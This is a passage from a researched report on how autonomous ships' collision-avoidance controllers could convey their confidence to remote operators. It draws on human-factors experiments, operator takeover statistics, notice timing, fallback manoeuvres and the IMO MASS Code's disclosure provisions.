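| "Somewhat confident" missions | 87% | 74% | 12.0 s | 4.5 |
| "Highly confident" missions | 91% | 64% | 10.3 s | 4.2 |

The last two rows are for the students with the label, who clearly used it. When it showed high confidence, they decided faster and accepted more of the aid's advice, both good and bad. When it showed only some confidence, they were slower and more sceptical. These shifts cancelled out, so the label brought no overall benefit.

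In half the missions, the students also saw more of the aid's reasoning. Without the confidence label, the extra reasoning raised correct acceptance from 85 to 91 per cent and sped up correct decisions by about a second, but barely changed correct rejection. The researchers had hoped that low confidence would prompt students to examine the reasoning more closely and so catch more errors, but they found no sign of this. That is discouraging for using confidence to direct an operator's checks, though these students had only one task and could examine every mission, whereas an operator with several ships cannot examine every decision.

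In an earlier experiment described in the same paper, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the aid was before each block of trials. Showing more of the aid's reasoning helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice when reliability was low, but it did not reduce overuse when reliability was high, perhaps because people saw little need to read the reasoning.

### Why pilots gained and students did not

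The takeover threshold offers one explanation for the conflicting results. In the vehicle task, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice were equally serious errors, so *L* equalled *K* and the threshold was 50 per cent. Both labels were above that, so a student with no other information should have accepted the advice whichever label it carried. The same holds roughly for Caskade, whose turn advice was right 59 per cent of the time even in the hardest encounters.

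The icing aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time. As the 2024 paper notes, that is worse than chance (50 per cent). Pilots who saw the low-confidence label therefore had good reason to change what they did.

On a ship, the threshold would be much higher than 50 per cent because a bad manoeuvre does far more harm than a needless takeover. A controller's confidence could often fall on either side of 95 per cent, which would make ships more like the icing case. This argument is based on the structure of the tasks, and other differences could explain the results, such as the pilots being experts and their display changing while they were flying. Experiments with graded alarms, which distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high", also found benefits when people were doing a second task at the same time.

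### Doubt about one thing

"Somewhat confident" describes the advice as a whole and doesn't identify what might be wrong with it. Some experiments instead displayed uncertainty about a particular fact. In one of these, the earlier test by Mercado and colleagues (2016), students reviewed an agent's plans for several vehicles. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reports that uncertain items appeared as faded symbols, with a sentence such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

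This display mainly helped students to reject bad plans, whereas the overall confidence label in the 2024 experiment left correct rejection unchanged. The comparison is only suggestive, because the results come from different experiments and Mercado's display added projections as well as uncertainty. A plausible reason for the difference is that a student who reads that fog may slow a vehicle knows to check the fog, but one who reads "60 per cent" has to check everything.

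Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, compared three displays for a similar task, defending a base with a team of uncrewed vehicles. The first showed only a map and proposed routes, the second added reasoning, and the third added uncertainties. With more information, participants performed better and calibrated their trust better. They reported no significant increase in workload but responded more slowly. Bhaskara reviews an earlier report on this line of work in which, for example, the agent reported that the length of a search was unknown and assumed to be short. Participants rated the display as less usable when it included uncertainty, but they correctly accepted the agent's proposals most often with it. Bhaskara notes that the report gave no statistics on whether this improvement was significant.

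Extra information can also make reliance worse if people can't tell what it implies. This happened in the earlier convoy experiments when the agent RoboLeader added the age of a report to its reason for a new route. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports that the ambiguous detail seemed to encourage complacency even in the second experiment, where participants had information about both routes. They performed worse and decided faster, so a fast decision is not by itself a good sign. Wright's dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (2016), adds that people with more information about the surroundings rejected more of the agent's recommendations, however much of its reasoning they saw.

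A bare "87%" could have an effect similar to that of the report's age, even though the age was not a confidence value. If the display doesn't say what the 87% refers to, the operator has no claim to check and may simply accept the turn.

### Five formats for the crossing encounter

The table shows five ways to display confidence in the 40-degree turn, again assuming a standard deviation of 2 knots in the target's speed. "Clear" means at least half a mile apart.

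| Format | What the operator would see | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "99.8% chance of passing clear" | Students avoiding ships: no effect |
| Words | "Highly confident of passing clear" | Students choosing vehicles: changed reliance, no net benefit |
| Colour bands | Planned track in green, because the chance is above 95% | Graded alarms: better than two-level alarms |
| Spread of predictions | The target's likely positions in 11.5 minutes, drawn as a bar 1.5 miles long | Uncertainty shown as an area instead of a table: helped non-experts |
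| What would change the decision | "Not clear if target turns more than 23° to port or makes under 4 knots" | Named uncertainties in vehicle tasks, never tested alone |

None of the five has a published test with navigators supervising a ship's controller, and no experiment has compared all of them.

Percentages are precise but have a poor record. Besides the Caskade result, the 2024 paper cites work by Bartlett and McCarley in which people used an aid to judge whether a picture had more blue or orange dots. The aid expressed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39:1 or as a percentage, and none of these formats improved people's use of it. However, percentages can change attitudes. In *Uncertainty on Display* (2025), pedestrians trusted an automated vehicle more when it displayed high confidence, and one said that a figure like 20 per cent made them question what the vehicle was doing.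 Twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, and eight said they would trust it less.

Words are quicker to read, but they need fixed meanings that suit the stakes. The 2024 experiment used "highly confident" for 90 per cent, which was reasonable for choosing a vehicle. On a ship where a bad manoeuvre does 20 times as much harm as a needless takeover, the same label would appear on manoeuvres that the operator should stop.

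Colour bands have the same difficulty at their edges. At 95.1 per cent the track is green and at 94.9 it is amber, although the risk has hardly changed. The edge should also depend on how likely a takeover is to succeed. In the earlier example, a turn with a 93 per cent chance of a clear pass would be amber for the officer on the bridge and green for the operator ashore.

A spread of predictions shows how large the error might be and in which direction. Kirschenbaum and colleagues (2014) compared tables of possible locations, courses and speeds with a graphical area of uncertainty. People were more accurate with the graphical display, but the improvement was significant only for non-experts, so operators with sea experience might gain less.

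A fixed picture can also mislead when both ships are moving. If the target makes 10 knots, the ships are closest 11.5 minutes after the turn. The bar for that moment covers target speeds from 6 to 14 knots, about 95 per cent of the possibilities, and its nearest end is about 1.1 miles from own ship. But if the target makes 6 knots, the ships are closest almost three minutes later, at less than 0.8 miles. An animated version, like the play-ahead function that navigators valued in the advice tool AIM, would show this later, closer approach.

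The last format turns the number into events that the operator can watch for on the radar. It also covers a turn by the target, which the 99.8 per cent leaves out. The controller can state the 23-degree limit even without a calibrated forecast of whether the other crew will turn. But the operator doesn't learn how likely either event is, and the statement cannot include a boat that the sensors have missed. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that predicted outcomes or simple comparisons of passing distances might work better than their percentage. This also favours displays about the encounter over those about the advice.

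### The case against showing a number

One objection is that an uncalibrated number is worse than none. Suppose the screen shows 97 per cent when the true chance of a clear pass is 85 per cent. With *L* at 20 times *K*, the operator lets the manoeuvre run at an expected loss of 3*K*, compared with 0.85*K* for a reliable takeover. Evidence on wrong advice supports the concern. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions, some with an aid and some without. Pilots with the aid handled the ice better than those without it when its information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information harmed performance most when the display commanded an action instead of reporting the aircraft's status.

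The objection is valid for percentages that nobody has checked. A controller should show a percentage only for outcomes it has a good record of forecasting, such as passing the other vessel at more than half a mile. Where it has no such record, omitting the number still leaves the operator to guess how reliable the turn is, so the display can state the doubt in words: "Target's speed uncertain, tracked for only two minutes."

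High confidence may also make operators passive, as Madsen and colleagues observed with other kinds of information. The vehicle experiment gives this some support. Students caught 64 per cent of the aid's errors when it was labelled "highly confident", against 74 per cent when it was somewhat confident. The researchers assigned the labels to missions at random within the correct and incorrect advice, so the missions should not have differed systematically in difficulty between labels.

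Whether that matters depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a system makes 100 highly confident proposals, of which 90 are good and 10 bad. Students would wrongly reject 3.6 fewer good proposals and accept one more bad one than if they treated the proposals like "somewhat confident" advice. That is a gain if both mistakes are equally harmful. But if accepting a bad manoeuvre is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the extra error does as much harm as 20 wrong rejections, and only 3.6 are avoided.

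If operators reacted to the label as strongly as the students did, it would do more good than harm only when the true confidence was above about 98 per cent. Designers could therefore reserve reassuring words and colours for manoeuvres above that level. The 40-degree turn would qualify if the controller also had good reason to expect the target to hold its course. Hiding the controller's proposal so that operators think for themselves looks less promising. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people examined additional information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their performance only when they also had a recommendation.

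Finally, operators might ignore probabilities when time is short. The Caskade students had eight seconds and showed no effect, but the vehicle students used their labels within 25 seconds, and the pilots used theirs while flying an approach. The 2024 paper suggests that people with less time to verify advice may rely more on its stated confidence. A ship's operator usually has minutes, but has less time when the controller detects a target late.

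A more likely problem is that busy operators will adopt a simple rule of taking over whenever confidence is low, much as the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice. If low confidence on a ship meant 85 per cent, this rule would produce almost six needless takeovers for each useful one. With *L* at 20 times *K*, taking over every time would still be better than letting every such manoeuvre run, but after so many needless takeovers operators might start to ignore the warning. A low-confidence display should therefore suggest a check before suggesting a takeover, for example: "Target may be slower than 8 knots. Compare radar and AIS speed."

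## Whether operators intervene when they should

A display can suggest a check or a takeover, but the operator still has to judge which encounters need one. Effective oversight means intervening when, and only when, the controller's manoeuvre calls for it. We can measure this by sensitivity, the share of bad manoeuvres that the operator takes over in time, and specificity, the share of good manoeuvres that the operator leaves alone. These correspond to correct rejection and correct acceptance in the reliance experiments, except that a late rejection counts as a miss.

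### Seven navigators on a ferry route

The most direct test of oversight on ships, published in 2024, used a full-size bridge simulator in Norway. Seven second-year deck officers each supervised an 80-metre container ship through the same eight encounters in random order, for a total of 56 runs. The researchers based the encounters on real ones, chosen from records of 1,010 crossings in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four miles wide that coastal ferries cross every half hour. In several of the real encounters, a crew had departed from the collision rules.

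Each run began when the navigator came onto the bridge and was told that the system had found a possible conflict. An extra electronic chart showed the original route and, as a dotted red line, the proposed deviation. It gave no reason, rule or confidence value. After one to two minutes the ship carried out the plan unless the navigator took over. The researchers had drawn the manoeuvres in advance instead of using a real controller, and had deliberately made some of them poor or dangerous. Three independent experts assessed the plans to establish when a takeover was needed.

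A takeover was needed in 28 runs, and the navigators made 28 takeovers, not counting any that came too late. At least seven of the takeovers they made were needless, and they missed the same number of needed ones, so sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy were all equal, at no more than 75 per cent.

The results varied widely between encounters. In scenario 8, all seven navigators took over, as they should have. In scenario 5, five of the seven took over although the experts saw no need, an accuracy of 29 per cent. The traffic in that encounter was harder to read because a ferry had departed from the crossing rule by giving way to a larger cruise ship. Two of the five needless takeovers led to a close-quarters situation. The navigators did not notice this, and in interviews afterwards they still believed they had understood the situation and acted adequately.

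Navigators varied as much as encounters did. One took over in seven of the eight runs, catching all four bad plans and stopping three of the four good ones. Another took over only twice, so missed at least two bad plans. The second navigator could have been more accurate, with up to 75 per cent of decisions correct against the first's 63. But if a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless takeover, as in the earlier examples, two misses do as much harm as 40 needless takeovers, and the first navigator made only three. Accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight, so it's a poor way to choose or certify operators.

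The researchers also asked the navigators how well they had understood the system's reasoning. Those who felt they understood it were not clearly more accurate, and they took over about as often as the others. With seven participants, the study could detect only a strong relationship. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about judging a display by asking operators whether it made sense to them.

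Some navigators took over needlessly even though they agreed with the system's plan. Several explained that they had wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as soon as possible instead of waiting for the system to start it. A "start now" button would have let them approve the plan early instead of steering by hand.

The experiment was small enough that, if the true rates were 70 per cent, chance alone could shift each measured rate by about 17 points in either direction. The navigators were also new to the system, and the researchers had selected difficult encounters. Supervision worked well in the simple encounters, where the reasons for the plan were mostly clear.

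### What the navigators could not see

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, questioned seven final-year deck officer students who had completed eight simulated encounters, four of them with poor plans. The ferry route, display type and minimum of 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre match those in the 2024 experiment. The participants were probably the same seven people, although neither publication states this.

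The participants had to imagine they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operations centre and that one had just signalled for help. Afterwards they gave their opinions on scales that the researchers converted to percentages. On average they rated the system's trustworthiness at 58 per cent and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44 per cent, with individual answers from 16 to 75. When asked whether any suggestion had been misleading, two of the seven said no, although half the plans they had seen were poor.

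One encounter confused almost everyone. Two ships were approaching from starboard. Own ship would have passed behind the first and only then turned to port, to widen its distance from the second, but the dotted line appeared to turn to port and pass ahead of both. A line on a chart shows where own ship will go but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. Marking the predicted positions of all three ships at the same few moments would have removed the ambiguity.

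All seven participants asked for a way to fast-forward the encounter and see the outcome. One proposal was for two animations, one of the manoeuvre and one of what would happen if the ship did nothing. Four participants wanted to know which collision rule the system was applying and why, three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of preference. Participants rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 per cent, but their understanding of how it formed its picture of the traffic at only 40 per cent. None of the reported requests was for a confidence value.

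### When bad proposals are rare

Half the plans in the experiment were bad, but a controller that was wrong half the time would never be deployed. If one plan in 100 were bad, and an operator had a sensitivity and specificity of 70 per cent, the operator would catch seven of the ten bad plans in every 1,000 and miss three. The operator would also take over needlessly in 30 per cent of the 990 good plans, or 297.

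If *b* is the share of proposals that are bad, *s* the sensitivity and *q* the specificity, the share of takeovers that are needed is:

$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

The table applies this to a thousand notices, with both rates at 70 per cent.

| Bad proposals | Caught | Missed | Needless takeovers | Share of takeovers that are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 350 | 150 | 150 | 70% |
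| 1 in 10 | 70 | 30 | 270 | 21% |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 3 | 297 | 2% |

The operator is equally skilled in every row, but as the controller improves, nearly all the takeovers become mistakes. If one proposal in 100 is bad, the operator would have to accept 99.3 per cent of the good proposals (the specificity) for half the takeovers to be needed.

Seven catches prevent seven bad manoeuvres. If more than about 2.4 per cent of those 297 needless takeovers created a danger just as serious, the operator would cause more harm than they prevented. In scenario 5, two out of five needless takeovers ended in close quarters. That was the worst encounter in the experiment, so 40 per cent is not typical, but the typical rate could be much lower and still exceed 2.4 per cent.

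Real operators would not keep to 70 per cent, because someone who has watched a controller get 99 encounters right will let the hundredth run. Needless takeovers would fall and misses would rise. If operators left 99 per cent of good manoeuvres alone (specificity) but stopped only 30 per cent of bad ones (sensitivity), a thousand notices would lead to about ten needless takeovers and three catches. Seven bad manoeuvres would go ahead, though the operators would look much calmer. A trial in which half the proposals are bad can compare two displays, but it can't predict how well either will work after a year in which almost nothing goes wrong.

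### What wears oversight down ashore

Hazard analyses identify the points at which an operator's action or inaction could cause an accident. In their review of maritime research, Zhang and colleagues found that these points cluster in handovers and emergencies, when someone who has not been steering suddenly has to take over.

Human-factors researchers call such a person "out of the loop". Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, looked for people who already had experience of this and chose ships' captains. A captain whom a junior officer calls to the bridge hasn't been following the traffic, and from the captain's point of view the ship has been running itself. The researchers surveyed 47 of them:

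| | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and understand the situation, emergency | 2.9 minutes |
| The same, routine call | 6.1 minutes |
| Time available in the most recent emergency | 10.3 minutes |
| Time available in the most stressful emergency | 8.1 minutes |

Nine captains said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and the longest time reported was ten minutes. Experience made no difference. These times are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk doesn't have to make. But an operator ashore has no colleague on the bridge to explain what is happening, and the captains' answers suggest that this matters. In their most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective.

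Supervising several ships adds to the delay. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 gamers and navigators in simulated emergencies. They performed worse with three ships instead of one, with 20 seconds instead of 60, and without decision support. Passively monitoring for half an hour instead of five minutes made them more bored but had only minor effects on performance. A real watch lasts for hours, so this result is only mildly reassuring.

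An operator may also be unavailable because they are dealing with another ship. Suppose that one person supervises six ships, each of which produces a notice every two hours on average, and that each notice takes five minutes to deal with. If the notices arrive independently, about 19 per cent of them would arrive less than five minutes after a notice from one of the other five ships, while the operator was still occupied.

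For *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch (2025) interviewed seven operators of uncrewed vessels and four specialists in developing, testing or certifying them. The operators lacked the motion, sound and vibration that a crew uses to recognise when a vessel is struggling. They compensated with cameras, for example by noticing that a boat was rolling much more than the forecast swell would explain, but speed and distance were hard to judge on camera. One participant described fishermen in the Caribbean whose canoes had no AIS or radar reflector and were the colour of breaking waves. The team noticed them more from the vessel's path than from the camera picture.

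If a controller turns to avoid a canoe that the operator can't see, a good turn looks like a fault, and the operator may cancel it. With a label such as "Turning for small boat, 300 metres ahead", the operator would at least know where to look. Better pictures would help too. The Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that combining panoramic screens, directional sound and more intuitive controls substantially improved remote operators' awareness in a Norwegian study.

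Alarms lose their effect when they're usually wrong. Another of Lynch's participants described how people get used to an alarm that is always on and stop checking whether there is a problem. If a controller signalled for help in every encounter, its operators would develop the same habit.

Lynch also analyses a drone accident at an airfield in Wales that shows how an intervention can go wrong. The drone's automatic landing system had aborted the landing, but its two pilots missed the alert. The camera picture and messages from air traffic control seemed to confirm their belief that the drone was already on the grass, so they cut its engine, and it crashed. The camera was not designed to support landings. The pilots had never practised this combination of failures, and their simulator covered about 71 emergencies, while the drone could produce 760 different failures and alerts. A large, unmistakable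 "landing aborted" message might have helped them, but more video would not necessarily have done so.

The connection is less dependable near land, where an operator is most likely to need it. Bokern (2025), reporting harbour tests for the German Aerospace Center, found that remote control over mobile networks generally met the required standard, but the signal weakened near dry docks and cranes. One provider's 5G service was stable, while another's older network lost many data packets, especially under heavy load.

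Handover between operators is a less obvious risk. Someone starting a shift takes over a set of ships, their current modes and any faults the last operator had learned to work around. Lynch recommends a standard handover procedure that includes written notes on these faults. An operator who knows that a ship's radar has been dropping targets all morning will trust a "no other traffic detected" message less than one who doesn't.

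### Getting an operator into the picture

Porathe's alarm window, which counts down to when the controller will act on its own, is meant for an operator who has been busy elsewhere. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) describes the design in more detail. An orange border marks the alert as a warning that doesn't require the operator to act yet. An icon shows the other ship from the angle at which an officer on the bridge would see it. Beside the icon, the window lists the weather, the visibility and whether the rule for restricted visibility applies, followed by a line or two of the controller's analysis, such as "Give-way vessel on port bow".

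The operator can click on another manoeuvre for own ship or another possible route for the other ship. If the other ship's crew say by radio that they are about to turn, the operator can select that route with one click, and the controller can then replan using the right assumption. This could prevent some needless takeovers, because an operator with information that the controller lacks could correct the assumption and leave the steering to the controller.

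Porathe doubts that operators who have not handled a ship for a long time can safely steer one by hand when they take control. Setting a heading and speed, or dragging points on the planned route, may be safer. A joystick would remain for emergencies.

Porathe also proposes operator readiness levels. A centre would schedule each operator for periods with a set number of ships and a maximum response time, mixing quiet ocean passages with harbour approaches. The ship's software would account for the current level. If the operator may need six minutes to respond, the software should plan for that delay.

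These proposed designs have not been tested. The 2024 experiment tested something much simpler than Porathe's window, so nobody yet knows how much the additions would raise sensitivity or specificity.

### When the notice must arrive

A notice has to leave time for the manoeuvre that the operator might choose instead, as well as for reading about the one proposed. The latest useful moment is therefore:

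$$t_{\text{notice}} = t_{\text{last start}} - t_{\text{link}} - t_{\text{understand}} - t_{\text{decide}}$$

In the crossing encounter, a 40-degree turn must start within seven minutes to keep the ships half a mile apart. If the operator needs three minutes to understand the situation and one to decide, and the link delay is negligible, the notice must arrive within three minutes, more than 12 minutes before the closest approach. If the radar first picked up the target at 4 miles, the tracker's prediction becomes dependable at about the same time, so there is no time to spare. An operator who needed five minutes to understand the situation would have to receive the notice within one minute, when the data are still poor, and one who needed ten could not start the turn in time even if notified immediately.

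The Norwegian researchers chose a window of one to two minutes because earlier predictions are less accurate and would produce more false alarms. Their navigators sometimes took over sooner, the quickest after 15 seconds. Yet the captains' answers suggest that someone who has not been following the ship needs more than two minutes to understand its situation.

Splitting the notice in two would ease this conflict. An early message could ask only for attention, for example "Decision likely in 5 minutes: crossing ship to starboard", and a second could present the plan once the track had settled. An early false alarm takes only a glance from the operator, while a later one can lead to a needless takeover. This proposal is based on the timing alone and needs testing with operators who supervise several ships.

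Late notices may also be unfair to operators. After trials with maritime practitioners, the University of York's *Boundaries of autonomy* project listed as one concern that remote operators could be unfairly blamed when automation fails. An operator who receives a notice one minute before the last safe turn becomes responsible for avoiding the collision without a real chance to do so.

### Which encounters should reach a person

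Confidence could help most if it were used to decide which encounters need a person at all, before anything appears on the screen. In this example, ten of a thousand encounters have bad proposals, and the same operator judges both good and bad proposals correctly 70 per cent of the time. The example assumes that takeovers always work and that missing a bad proposal does as much harm as 20 needless takeovers. The last column gives the total harm as an equivalent number of needless takeovers.

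| Encounters referred to the operator | Bad manoeuvres that go ahead | Needless takeovers | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| All 1,000 | 3 | 297 | 357 |
| The 100 with the lowest confidence, including 8 of the bad ones | 4.4 | 28 | 116 |
| 100 at random, including 1 of the bad ones | 9.3 | 30 | 216 |

Under these assumptions, referring every encounter to the operator is worse than referring none. Referring only the doubtful encounters is much better than either, but only if low confidence identifies the bad proposals. If it doesn't, the result is like the last row, and the ship would do better without referrals. Referrals help only if at least 2 in every 100 referred proposals are bad. Designers can check this rate in the controller's record before they rely on its confidence to filter notices.

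Doubtful encounters are also likely to be hard, and the Norwegian navigators did worse in hard encounters. If the operator were right only half the time on the referred encounters, total harm would be 166, still lower than with no referrals. Sending fewer notices would also make them less likely to arrive close together. With a tenth as many, the chance that another of the six ships had sent one in the previous five minutes would fall from 19 per cent to 2 per cent.

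Two bad proposals still never reach anyone, because the controller was confident and wrong. It may have missed a boat. The system should therefore notify operators, whatever the controller's confidence, when radar and AIS data conflict about a target, when another ship calls by radio or sounds five blasts, or when the encounter falls outside the conditions in which the controller was tested. Operators could also look at a few randomly chosen encounters in which the controller was confident, which would keep them in practice and might uncover a fault that the controller can't report.

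### If nobody answers

Sooner or later a notice will go unanswered because the operator is busy or the link has failed. MARIN, the Dutch maritime research institute, considers a total loss of connection a critical risk when inland vessels are steered remotely. It concludes that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as software that can hold a safe position or track.

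The right fallback depends on where the ship is. Porathe suggests that a ship alone in mid-ocean could carry on for a while, but one in a busy lane of the English Channel should check for traffic, leave the lane and then stop, while broadcasting a warning. During a short outage, a copy of the ship's decision software in the control centre could estimate what the ship is doing, so the operator would not return to a blank screen. The display should show the estimate's age, because the estimate would soon go out of date.

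A fallback that doesn't account for the ship's surroundings can be worse than the fault. In 2019 the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all four of its generators in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people aboard, and drifted to within a ship's length of running aground. According to Porathe's reconstruction, the automation shut the generators down to protect them from low oil pressure, without input from the crew on the timing. That morning the engine control room had received 18 low-oil alarms, and each cleared within seconds.

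For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues propose that the ship make a single cautious manoeuvre between the alert and the operator's response, or none if it finds no suitable one. The manoeuvre is meant to gain time, and the operator can override it immediately. People seem to do the same. In a simulator test of sudden handovers, the students and junior officers who avoided a collision reacted quickly to gain time and distance, while captains took longer and assessed the situation first.

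The cautious manoeuvre may differ from the one the controller ranks highest. In the crossing encounter, the controller ranks the 40-degree turn highest, but if it requests help because the target's speed is uncertain and nobody replies, 60 degrees is the better default. The larger turn leaves more room for error, and the operator can shorten the detour later. The notice should state this default and when it will start: "Target speed uncertain. Without an answer in 2 minutes, own ship turns 60° to starboard."

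## What approval rules require a controller to disclose

No international rule requires a controller to show its operator that a target's speed is uncertain, or what the ship will do if nobody responds. The closest equivalent is the MASS Code, which IMO adopted in May 2026. The code is voluntary and its provisions use "should" throughout, but flag states, the countries that register ships, can use it when deciding whether to approve an autonomous ship.

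### Which ships, and from when

The code covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, but not passenger ferries. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the size threshold as 500 gross tonnage, and IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships as far as practicable. Because the code applies to individual functions, its collision-avoidance provisions can apply to a fully crewed cargo ship if software avoids collisions by itself, even though officers do everything else.

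A mandatory version should follow by 1 July 2030 and enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036.

Before then, IMO plans an experience-building phase to collect evidence on how the voluntary code works in practice. The committee agreed to the phase in May, but its working group had no time to design it. The task passed to the next session, which IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) announces for mid-December, so the phase still had no framework in the first week of that month.

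The committee also deferred to this phase Saudi Arabia's proposal to include human-automation interaction in the code. That topic would cover what information a controller should give its operator, so IMO may return to the question before the code becomes binding.

### What the code calls for

The code's provisions on what people should know are spread over several chapters. The last column of the table shows what a designer could infer from them for the crossing encounter, but the code contains no such examples.

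| Provision | What it calls for | A possible inference |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design (9.2) | Design that takes account of users' competence, tasks and working environment | A different first screen for an operator ashore than for an officer on the bridge |
| Human oversight (8.7) | "Ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness | A notice several minutes before the last useful moment to turn |
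| Transparency (9.13) | Transparency in system operations and decision-making | The planned turn, with a reason |
| Controllability (10.7) | "Accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" | No percentage without the outcome it refers to |
| Alerts (13.3) | Enough information to understand the consequences and choose an action | "CPA 0.36 miles in 15 minutes if neither ship turns" |
| Situation awareness in navigation (16.4.2) | Access to the system's information and analysis "as necessary" | Track quality and the comparison of manoeuvres, on request |
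| Remote operations (18.2) | Knowledge of the link's status and of where control lies | A link indicator and the name of the station in control |

The transparency provision is a single sentence. The paragraph on software (10.4) is longer, but it is less demanding than its heading, "Transparency and explainability", suggests. Under 10.4, software should be explainable for all decision-making processes, so that the relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates. Endsley calls this understanding a mental model. A good manual and a training course could arguably provide it, even if the screen never showed the reason for a particular turn.

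The alert provisions apply closer to the moment of decision. The station that handles an alarm about a dangerous target should show the cause, at least on request, with related information to support a decision. Each situation should raise only one alert, if practicable. A designer who wants an early message to draw attention and a later one to present the plan could comply by updating one alert instead of raising two.

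Under paragraph 16.4.3 of the code, a collision-avoidance decision should be timely and based on an assessment of the risk, and it should not create another intolerable risk. The paragraph does not call for the controller to inform anyone.

The neighbouring paragraphs on the voyage plan are stricter. The system should not be able to use a modified plan until the master has approved it, and it should alert the master if circumstances require a deviation from the plan. A 40-degree avoiding turn is more naturally read as a temporary deviation than as a modification needing approval, because the code deals with avoidance separately. The master should then receive an alert, but its timing depends on how the designer interprets "deviation". If the ship may stray half a mile from its route, a 40-degree turn at 12 knots takes it past that limit after almost four minutes. An alert triggered by the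 ship's position would therefore come well after the turn had begun, while one triggered by the decision to turn could come before it.

### What it leaves out

The words "confidence" and "uncertainty" do not appear in the code. It also doesn't call for the controller to suggest alternative manoeuvres for avoiding a collision. Under chapter 19, however, the system that monitors a ship's stability should be able to suggest corrective actions, including changes of speed and course to suit the waves. This may be because stability software mainly advises, whereas a collision-avoidance controller can act. But an operator who overrides the controller needs suggestions just as much as one who is correcting a stability problem.

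The code comes closest to addressing a controller's doubt in its provisions on the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system can work as intended. A system should be able to detect whether it is inside its domain. If the system is critical to the ship's operation, the code gives leaving the domain, or being about to leave it, as an example of grounds for an alert. This covers one kind of confidence, that the encounter resembles those the controller was designed for. But the check gives only a yes or no. If the domain allows five other ships within six miles, a sixth could trigger an alert, while a single badly tracked target in open water might not.

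The code defines situational awareness as including the "projection" of future status, so a designer can infer that "sufficient information" should include the expected passing distance. Operators should also be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, which they can hardly do for a predicted track without knowing how large its error might be. These inferences are reasonable, but a flag state could accept a display that followed none of them, because the code does not define "sufficient" or "appropriate".

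IMO has good reasons for not prescribing a format. It meant the code to set goals and leave the choice of technology open. A compulsory percentage might have filled screens with uncalibrated numbers, and experiments do not show which format works best. These reasons are weaker against a requirement to disclose doubt in some form. The COLREGs already make doubt a reason to act, so requiring the controller to notify the operator when it applies one of the COLREGs' rules for cases of doubt would not favour any technology.

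### When the master is ashore

The code keeps a human master responsible in every mode. The master may work from a remote operations centre only if nobody is aboard. One master can take over from another during a voyage, provided only one is responsible at a time and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over. The code does not limit the number of ships per master. The committee decided that separate provisions on delegating the master's duties were unnecessary at this stage.

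This responsibility supports a common-sense argument that someone who answers for a decision must be able to know the reasons for it in time to change it. If a controller makes a dangerous turn and the master learns of it when the ships are half a mile apart, it seems unfair to hold the master responsible. The provision for ample time and sufficient information also supports this argument.

If the argument held in that strong form, ordinary practice at sea would also be unacceptable. The master of a conventional ship sleeps while another officer keeps the watch, and is still accountable for the ship. This is reasonable mostly because the master already knows the officer's qualifications and record, has left instructions on when to call, and can expect a call if the officer is in doubt. The officer is also accountable for the turn.

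Some of this arrangement can carry over to a controller, since its master can know its record and limit what it does alone. But the controller cannot share the blame, and it will call for help only in the circumstances its designers provided for. The argument therefore holds in a narrower form. When an encounter goes beyond what the master has knowingly left to the controller, the master must see the grounds for the controller's decision in time to act.

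For example, the master's standing instruction might let the controller act alone if the chance of passing within half a mile is below 1 per cent. In the crossing encounter, the controller could then make the 40-degree turn (0.2 per cent) without calling the master, but would have to call before slowing to 5 knots (11 per cent). To give such an instruction sensibly, the master needs to know before the voyage how accurate the controller's stated probabilities have been. During the voyage, the controller has to call when the chance is about to exceed the limit.

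Disclosure can also make the master's position worse if it comes too late. If "11 per cent chance of a close pass" appears for twenty seconds while the master is dealing with another ship, the master gains no real control, but there is evidence that the warning was on the screen. A notice should therefore count as disclosure only if it leaves time to understand the encounter and act. When the controller has to turn within seconds, nobody can review the decision first, so responsibility has to depend on what people did beforehand. Under the code, the companies that develop, deploy or operate the software should be accountable for it (10.5), but the code does not specify how to divide responsibility between them and the master.

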